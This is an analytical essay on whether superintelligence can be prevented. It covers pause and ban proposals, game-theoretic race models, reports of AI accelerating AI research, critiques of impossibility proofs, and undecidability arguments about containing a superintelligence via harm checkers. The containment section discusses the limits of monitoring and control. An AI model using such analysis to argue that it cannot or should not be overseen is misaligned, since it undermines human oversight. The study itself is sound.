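# Whether superintelligence can be prevented from being built

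## What preventing superintelligence would mean

Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) traces one version of the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design even better machines, and that human intelligence would then fall far behind. This remained a theoretical worry for half a century. By 2026 several companies were openly trying to build such a system, and many researchers, including some inside those companies, were asking whether anything could stop them. The three proposed answers are a proof that superintelligence is impossible to build or to make safe, an agreement among those able to build it, and a decision to stop the research.

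Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a human. The size of the gap between the two depends on the definitions used. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, makes it very large. It defines human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and doing so perhaps ten times faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, requires only that an AI be substantially smarter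 than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition and still fall far short of DeepMind's, which matters when a definition has to be written into law. Legislators have since drawn the line in yet other places.

The term AGI has held up less well than "superintelligence", because people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and had already announced in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. When Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed. The sample is small, but it suggests that superintelligence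 would be easier to prohibit than AGI, because few researchers think superintelligence is already here.

### Four outcomes that pass for prevention

People who talk about preventing superintelligence may mean any of four outcomes, and much of the disagreement about whether prevention "works" comes from confusing them.

In the most demanding sense, preventing superintelligence means that nobody ever builds it. That would need a permanent halt (a stop that covers everyone able to build it), lasting through every change of government and every fall in the price of computing.

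The best-known proposals ask for something weaker, that nobody build superintelligence until a condition is met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would end only once most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly backs building it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote it as the starting point of their analysis in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Scher and colleagues think their version might last decades. These proposals describe a pause, which ends on a stated date or when a stated condition is met, rather than a ban, which is a legal prohibition with no stated end. Somebody has to be able to tell when the condition is met, and if it can never be met, as some of the proofs would imply, the pause is effectively permanent.

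Prevention could also mean delay, where somebody still builds superintelligence but later than they otherwise would have. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it, so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time, and the delay may be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

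The last possible outcome is that fewer actors build superintelligence. One government could race ahead while slowing its opponents, or several could pool their work in a joint project. Scher and colleagues reject both strategies because superintelligence would still be built, and nobody yet knows how to make it pursue the aims its makers intend (the alignment problem). I suspect this outcome gets called prevention only because it involves similar tools. Controls on chip exports, for example, can help create a monopoly as well as a halt.

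Each of the three means would have to meet different requirements. A proof that nobody can build superintelligence would make treaties and inspectors unnecessary, but it would have to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of, and apply to the system defined above rather than to an idealised perfect mind. A proof that nobody can make superintelligence safe would not prevent it from being built unless it persuaded the people who would otherwise build it. An agreement would have to bind everyone able to build superintelligence, let each party check that the others comply (verification), and keep doing both as the number of able parties grows. A decision to stop the research would have to halt work that goes on mostly inside a few companies, including the growing share they now delegate to AI systems.

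### What building one takes

Nobody knows how to build superintelligence, so the best available guide to what it would require is what goes into a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building a frontier model takes specialised chips, a great deal of computation on them, methods, and people skilled enough to make the methods work.

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times more computation each year and that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, so the compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency,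 which is how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability, has also improved, by about threefold a year on older estimates and about sixfold on a more recent one.

The last figure makes trouble for any halt that works by capping training compute. At threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today takes 10^24 in a little over two years; at sixfold, in about fifteen months. A fixed cap therefore starts to leak as soon as it comes into force, unless the halt stops the methods from improving as well. (It might slow them, if it takes away the large experiments. By how much is anyone's guess.)

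Outsiders can see some of these inputs much more easily than others. Chips are easy to see because they are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, draw a lot of power, and are needed by the thousands for a frontier project. Training compute is partly visible. Anyone who can count the chips can estimate its upper limit, but needs access to the machines to tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Skilled people also leave traces, and an inspector with legal powers could question them. Methods are almost invisible, so Scher and colleagues fall back on interviews and whistleblowers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders find it hard to judge how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading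 companies.

### How near it is thought to be

The input to AI progress that outsiders can't see may also be the one that changed most in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with METR's finding. Its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research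 and development, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises; no measured area runs without people, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, in a document quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Forecasts still differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition that Lee (2026) sets out in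 *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. AI must be better than top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. That panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months by more than AI experts had. The slow forecasts therefore look weaker than they did in spring, but the fast ones rely heavily on one report whose evidence readers cannot check.

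### A race between two rivals

Whether a halt can hold depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Suppose two rivals, companies or states, can each build superintelligence or halt. If both halt, each gets 0. If one builds alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both build, each gets 2, since neither ends up with a lead. But whenever anyone builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with −100 instead of these payoffs. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

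A lone builder then expects 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is 10 − 110p. The same sum for the other cases gives:

| One side | Its rival | Expected payoff to the first side | At p = 5% | At p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Halts | 10 − 110p | 4.5 | −12 |
| Halts | Builds | −5 − 95p | −9.75 | −24 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 − 102p | −3.1 | −18.4 |

If the rival builds, building is better than halting by (2 − 102p) − (−5 − 95p) = 7(1 − p), which is positive at every p below 1. The danger exists either way, so a side may as well try for the prize. If the rival halts, building is better only when 10 − 110p is above 0, which means p below 1/11, or about 9%. Both sides prefer a joint halt to a joint race when 2 − 102p is below 0, which means p above 1/51, or about 2%.

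When p is below 2%, both sides would rather race than halt, though everyone else may disagree. Between 2% and 9%, they face a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by building, whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both halted. A joint halt then requires a penalty for cheating, because even a side that is certain its rival will halt gains by building. At p = 5%, the gain from cheating is 4.5, so the expected penalty has to exceed 4.5. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty itself has to exceed 9.

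When p is above 9%, that temptation is gone. A side that is sure its rival will halt prefers to halt too, but a side that expects its rival to build still builds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. To halt, each side needs trustworthy information about the other, but in this model the confidence required falls as p rises. At p = 10%, a side does better by halting only if it is at least 86% sure its rival will halt. At p = 20%, 32% is enough.

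Roussel and colleagues model two states and set the catastrophic risk of racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers. With the payoffs above, that risk would make the race an assurance game. But governments act on the risk they believe in, and the example assumes that both believe in the same one. If one side puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first builds no matter what, and the second builds too if it knows this. Roussel and colleagues also let the rivals differ in strength, and find cases where the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

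The example also assumes that racing does not raise p. In a similar game, Conitzer finds that a large enough risk produces an assurance game if the harm is the same however many build, but makes building a mistake whatever the rival does if the harms add up. The numbers above give a similar result. If each project carries its own independent p, building in response to a rival stops being worthwhile at about 7%, and above 9% halting is better whatever the rival does. Conitzer suspects that the truth is somewhere in between. Racing may also make each project more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushes players towards unsafe choices.

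Unlike the rivals in the example, real rivals can also watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed of development at every moment. A pattern is stable if neither firm gains by departing from it. At low risk only racing is stable, at middling risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing is. This is more hopeful than the one-shot example, where a joint race stays stable at any p below 1, but it depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. If firms keep new models in-house for some time before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. METR found three such unreleased models at Anthropic, with training runs completed between July and October 2026.

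### Four questions to ask of any restriction

No one can look up the real value of p, so earlier attempts to restrict a technology are better evidence than invented payoffs. How useful they are depends on how closely they resemble an attempt to prevent superintelligence, which we can judge by asking four questions.

A restriction on a technology that already exists has to take something away from people who own it and have uses for it. If the technology hasn't been built, there are no owners to resist the restriction, but it is also less certain that there is anything to give up. That uncertainty can favor a pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states that are confident they can build superintelligence are more inclined to race, and moderate doubt widens the range of cases in which pausing makes sense.

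An agreement to halt development is easier to maintain between two parties than among twenty, but if it leaves out one capable actor, it only gives that actor the lead. Scher and colleagues think that an agreement between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would be undermined by the actor next closest to building superintelligence, probably within a couple of years.

How easily others could detect a breach matters in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma it determines how large the penalty must be, and in an assurance game it determines how sure each side can be that the other is complying. A ban on something that requires a large, conspicuous plant is a poor guide to a ban on something a few people can do at their desks, and frontier AI has features of both.

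Governments give up weapons they never much wanted more readily than they give up a lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would forgo useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

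## The claimed proofs that human-level AI cannot be built

A proof that nobody can build human-level AI would probably spare governments all of those burdens, since most plans for building superintelligence involve building human-level AI first. People have long made many arguments that human-level AI is impossible, but few of these arguments are proofs. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translated the best-known ones into the language of the theory of computation. He found that a surprising number reduce to the claim that a machine might be able to run a program that uses language at a human level, but no machine could learn that program from a feasible amount of data.

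In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning possible in principle but requiring astronomical resources as the problem grows. They conclude that whatever AI companies produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy".

### Learning to behave like a person

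Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, with error-free data and free use of every machine learning method, present or future. Ingenia observes what people do in various situations and looks for a program that behaves roughly as they do.

To make this precise, they write each situation s as a string of n bits, so that n measures how complicated situations can get. Behaviours are bit strings too. B is the finite set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the subset that a human might display in situation s. A distribution D yields pairs of situations and human behaviours, and Ingenia can sample from it. The program has to fit into the available memory, K. AI-by-Learning is then the problem of finding a program A, no longer than K, for which

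Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A, faced with a situation from D, does something a human might do. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would do so, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but for large n it has to stay above 1/n^d, for some fixed d. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

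This is a very low bar. Suppose there are a million possible behaviours, and a human might display 100 of them in a given situation. Random guessing then succeeds one time in 10,000. If n = 1,000 and the program must beat guessing by 1/n, it has to do something a human might do in only about one situation in 900.

Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that a suitable program exists, since they assume that human cognition is a form of computation, and they allow that the program may run quickly. But according to their Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable, which means that no method can find the program in a practical amount of time as n grows.

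### The reduction

The proof uses a standard technique called reduction. To show that a new problem is hard, you show that a fast method for it would also give you a fast method for some old problem whose hardness somebody has already established. The old problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw as many pairs (x, y) as you have time for, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and you have a guarantee that one of two things is true:

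- Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x without ever being wrong.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell perfect prediction from coin-flipping. This is hard because even when a perfect program exists, the data may look like noise to anyone who doesn't have the program, much as an encrypted message does to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design for which nobody has found one.

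Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. For example, let n = 400, c = 1/2, and ε = δ = 1/400. Ingenia could then feed the method pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each x as a "situation" and each y as the "behaviour", and set K equal to k. One of the two possible behaviours is right, so guessing scores 50%.

If a perfect program exists, each run of the method has at least a 1 in 400 chance of producing a program that is right at least 50.25% of the time, so 2,000 runs have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. If no good program exists, nothing the method produces can be right more than about 50.0001% of the time. Ten million fresh samples per program are enough to tell these two scores apart. All the numbers grow only polynomially with n, so the procedure counts as a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia's method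 can't exist.

Guerzhoy points out that arguments of this kind rely on P ≠ NP and on a related assumption about methods that use randomness. Most computer scientists believe both, but nobody has proved either. The claim that human-level AI is *provably* infeasible is therefore a little too strong, even if everything else in the argument works, though it would be odd to reject the theorem on that ground alone.

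### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues fails because the distribution D changes its meaning partway through. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce AI-by-Learning, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could therefore be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on those other distributions without contradiction.

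The reduction is valid only if Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The appendix to the original paper does require a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". That makes the theorem about a universal learning machine, and computer scientists have known in broad terms since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that no efficient one exists. Human behaviour, by contrast, is one particular, highly structured distribution. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and what people see has the structure of natural images.

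Guerzhoy checks the proof by applying it to other tasks. The first is learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. If each photograph is treated as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", the proof applies unchanged and implies that this task is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. This example is open to the objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while the theorem concerns what happens as problems grow. Guerzhoy's second example, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, avoids that objection because the task stays easy however large the images get. The proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

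The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. Guerzhoy compares it with satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. This problem is NP-hard in general, but it can be solved quickly if every clause of the formula has only two alternatives (2-SAT). A clause like "x or y" amounts to "if not x, then y", so you can follow the chains of implications and check whether any variable both implies its opposite and is implied by it. To show that a given formula is hard, you have to examine that formula. Van Rooij and colleagues don't examine human behaviour in this way. The only mathematical property they give it is that a computer can sample from it efficiently.

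"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" answers the charge that its model is unrealistic by arguing that every idealisation makes the job of Ingenia, its hypothetical engineer, easier than that of real engineers. It concludes that the real job must be at least as hard. But the model also requires a method to succeed on every distribution, which makes Ingenia's job far harder, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

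I find no gap in this objection that the later literature fills.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem as an established result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without mentioning the critique. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. In Radboud University's press release *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij adds that companies won't even get close, however much they spend. Neither text gives a reason why human behaviour in particular should be hard to learn.

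Guerzhoy, for his part, doesn't claim that a machine can learn it. Nobody has proved that either.

### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would have to start from a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some property that makes it hard to learn, and nobody has such a description. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best on all problems, but a well-chosen bias can greatly improve learning on a particular problem. For example, convolutional networks do well on photographs because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in the image. Perhaps nobody will ever find a bias that suits human behaviour that well, but a proof would have to show that none exists.

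Another way to repair the proof would be to look for particular human behaviours that cannot be learned. Van Rooij and colleagues think that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If so, a person could compute a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the output, and no method could learn that behaviour from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms. He adds that the steps they write down may make learning easier, and that the complicated algorithms they do carry out probably exist as computer code, which a learning system could read.

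It is easy to find human behavior that machines cannot learn to predict but that has no bearing on intelligence. For example, no machine can learn to predict the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key, but neither can another human. A proof based on unlearnable behavior therefore also has to show that the behavior matters to intelligence.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would only show how fast the required computation grows as situations become more complicated. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish whether that computation is out of reach for situations as complicated as the ones people face.

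Guerzhoy makes a more ambitious argument from natural history. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, he reasons, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This seems too quick, for the reason he himself gives about 2-SAT. Evolution solved one case, which doesn't make a whole class of problems easy. But that is the case that matters for whether human-level AI can be built. Unless we were extraordinarily lucky, natural processes could solve it in a few billion years, without any samples of human behaviour to learn from.

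### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument, if it worked, would rule out all human-level programs, including those not learned from data. The philosopher J. R. Lucas put it forward in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement. A computer program that proves theorems is such a system. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, whatever the program, so no program is equal to the mathematician. Penrose suggests that thinking may be a kind of computation that no ordinary computer can carry out, but he does not infer that the mind is outside physics.

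The standard reply is that the mathematician can't see this either. Gödel's theorem establishes that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the program can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be possible for a simple system, but nobody is in a position to know it for one as complicated as a human mind, and people do contradict themselves. Even Bui (2025), who thinks that current neural networks cannot reach human-level AI at any scale, includes an appendix against the Gödel argument in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*.

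### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend an argument from their earlier book that is more about modelling than computing. They say that computers run mathematical models and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a mind. They contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, with complex systems, such as a human being in a social environment. In their view, a complex system is never in equilibrium, has no stable set of possible states, and depends on its context. They conclude that mathematics can describe it only partially and for limited purposes, so faster computers won't help.

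The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one instance for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many instances at once. The example of a non-ergodic process, taken from Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

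Machine learning minimises errors on past data, and its guarantees hold only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this condition, so success on past data can't guarantee success later.

That is plausible, but the absence of a guarantee does not show impossibility. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet two multipliers and a coin describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. But then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model, and that is what they needed to establish. They also count all of inanimate nature as complex in their sense, including the weather, which meteorologists forecast usefully with approximate models. And they hold that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so some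 physical systems can do it, which leaves the question of why only evolved ones could.

They also answer the objection that brains are physical systems, and computers can simulate physical systems. The strongest version relies on David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain. They respond similarly to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The right network may exist, they argue, without anyone being able to find it.

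These are fair replies to someone who thinks physics alone guarantees human-level AI. They do little to show that human-level AI is impossible, because AI developers aren't trying to simulate a brain particle by particle. Nobody wrote down the equations of English grammar before training a language model, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such models get syntax mostly right.

### Benchmarks and results in 2026

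They answer the other objection, that benchmark scores keep rising, by saying that the benchmarks are bad. The best models scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. SWE-bench Pro uses some private code to prevent this, and leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out.

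Landgrebe and Smith concede that the newer test is also harder, which explains part of the gap. But the 23% figure was about a year old when they cited it. The audit mostly shows that the older benchmark's score is hard to interpret, because memorised answers inflate it and some of the flawed tests lower it by rejecting correct solutions.

Some results of 2026 are easier to interpret, because nobody had the answers beforehand and so a model can't have memorised them. Genewein and colleagues list several: a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow; hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step; a 500,000-line codebase that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks; and nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that an AI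 system found, confirmed and drafted patches for. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. If they mean this literally, it has already proved false.

Still, such results don't refute the claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Mathematics and programming are close to what Landgrebe and Smith call logic systems, which have fixed rules and a reliable way to check answers. Their argument is about open-ended situations, such as a conversation in which people's intentions keep shifting. Any list of successes also covers only some tasks, and general intelligence has to cover tasks nobody thought to list.

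The Ingenia theorem is even harder to refute by experiment, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and every test has a finite n. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on this when they argue that an AI that looks very human-like has not been tested critically enough. But they also claim that existing systems fail to meet the low standard in their inequality, which is hard to believe. In the example above, the standard was to do something humanly possible in one situation out of 900. A chatbot that can hold an ordinary conversation does much better than that in the situations people are likely to put to it.

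### Outperforming people without copying them

Even if the Ingenia theorem were repaired so that it held for human behaviour, it would rule out a program that does what people do, whereas a superintelligence is a program that does intellectual work better than they do. B(s) contains the behaviours a human might display, so under the inequality a chess program that finds a winning move no human would play has failed in that position. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became far stronger than any human player.

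The same approach may work more widely. Genewein and colleagues think developers who run out of good human data may be able to train on data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. A theorem about learning from samples of human behaviour doesn't cover such training. One could restate AI-by-Learning with correct answers in place of human ones, and the reduction would still be valid, but Guerzhoy's objection would still apply.

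Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can get around the theorem by building human cognition piece by piece, since a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole. This argument is no stronger than the theorem it depends on. It also wouldn't rule out assembling a collection of systems that each outperform people at a different job.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if sound, would apply to any machine that had to cope with open-ended situations, whether or not it imitated people. But it would not rule out superhuman AI in mathematics, programming and perhaps much of AI research. Such a system might never meet the definition of superintelligence, because it would be very bad at tasks such as negotiation, but a government worried about automated hacking would still have reason to restrict it.

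Any intelligence has limits. *Impossibility Results in AI (2021)*, a survey, classes intractability as one of the main sources of impossibility theorems, along with others such as unavoidable trade-offs. Pebblebed, an investment firm, argues in a blog post that AI systems will keep running into computationally hard problems however clever they are, and that this is why serious people mostly don't expect strong AI to make cryptography obsolete. That expectation is reasonable for well-designed codes. But humans face the same hard problems, and a superintelligence only has to do better than humans. Like humans, it can also find approximate answers or look for the cases that happen to be easy.

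Mathematics is a good example of how little a hardness result may predict. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) defends the premise that computability and complexity theory accurately measure how difficult it is to discover proofs, and recounts how a combinatorial explosion of possibilities disappointed the early hopes for automated theorem proving. Finding proofs is no easier in the worst case now than it was then, and AI systems are producing them by the hundred. (Genewein and colleagues also mention candidate refutations, by AI systems, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long satisfiability takes to solve. If one of them held up, some hard problems would be less hard than most people thought, though not necessarily easy.)

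Physics also limits computation, but the limits are far above what the brain achieves. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at that limit. Even if each arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits, a 20-watt computer operating at the limit could do all the training computation of DeepSeek-R1 in about a week. No one knows how to build such a computer, but a superintelligence wouldn't need one. Genewein and colleagues are surely right that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate, but it could still far exceed the best humans.

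## The proofs that a superintelligence cannot be guaranteed safe

No known result in mathematics or physics rules out building a superintelligence. Other proofs are meant to show that nobody could ever be certain a superintelligence was safe. They rest on theorems from the 1930s and 1950s that computer scientists no longer dispute, though they disagree about how much those theorems imply for AI. It is also unclear whether people would decide not to build a superintelligence if they couldn't guarantee its safety.

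### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Usually a programmer can tell which kind a program is, but not always:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

This program tries 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3), 8 (3 + 5) and so on, and stops only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof, so nobody knows whether these four lines of code ever finish.

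The halting problem is to find one procedure that answers this question for every program. Call it halts(p, x). It takes a program p and an input x, and after a finite time it correctly answers yes if p would stop on x and no if p would run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If you had one, you could write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
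    else:
        stop
```

The program contrary takes the code of a program p, uses halts to check whether p would stop when fed its own code, and then does the opposite. When contrary is fed its own code, it runs forever if halts returns yes and stops if halts returns no. Both answers are wrong, so halts can't exist. A question like this is undecidable, which means no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

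Particular cases may still be easy. A program that prints one line and ends obviously halts, and somebody might settle the Goldbach program tomorrow.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned the halting problem into a theorem about dangerous AI, which they had already circulated in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). By containment they mean a control strategy that stops an AI from acting when its actions would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that works out whether a program R will harm humans when it receives D, a description of the state of the world. To show that no such procedure exists, they write a program of their own:

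```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm_humans()
```

T runs in isolation and only calculates, so running it hurts nobody. The last line can be any harmful action that takes a finite time, and the program reaches it only if T finishes. So halt_harm harms people if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who had the Harm procedure could give it halt_harm with any T and I, and learn whether T halts on I. But Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every T and I, so the Harm procedure can't exist.

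The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a concrete case by replacing T with the Goldbach program. The resulting program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true and dangerous if it is false, so a perfect harm checker would have to settle a problem that has been open for nearly three centuries.

To extend the theorem from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that containing it would require solving the halting problem.

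This assumption is too weak to support the conclusion. A machine could run whatever program it is given and print "done" if the program finishes. It would meet the assumption, because it can run any program and its programming language could well include a harmful command that its own code never uses. Yet it would never harm anyone, which can be proved in one line. A machine's behaviour would be undecidable if it were disposed to act in the world on the results of whatever program it runs, but the ability to run every program doesn't imply that disposition.

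The theorem also proves less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that never approves a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A checker that blocks everything never lets a harmful program through, but it is useless. One that approves only programs with a proof of safety is just as reliable and somewhat more useful. The 2021 version adds to the preprint a remark that in the best case an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" remains, but those errors could all be refusals to run harmless programs. In *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the co-authors, made the much stronger claim that the result shows control "would not be possible".

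### Rice's theorem

The argument also applies to properties other than harm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't, is undecidable.

The proof uses the same trick. Take a program that runs forever and never does anything visible, and suppose it lacks the property in question. Pick another program, q, that has it. Now write a program that silently runs T on I and, if T finishes, behaves exactly like q. The new program has the property if and only if T halts on I, so a procedure that could detect the property in every program would solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, pick a q that lacks it, and the argument goes through in reverse.)

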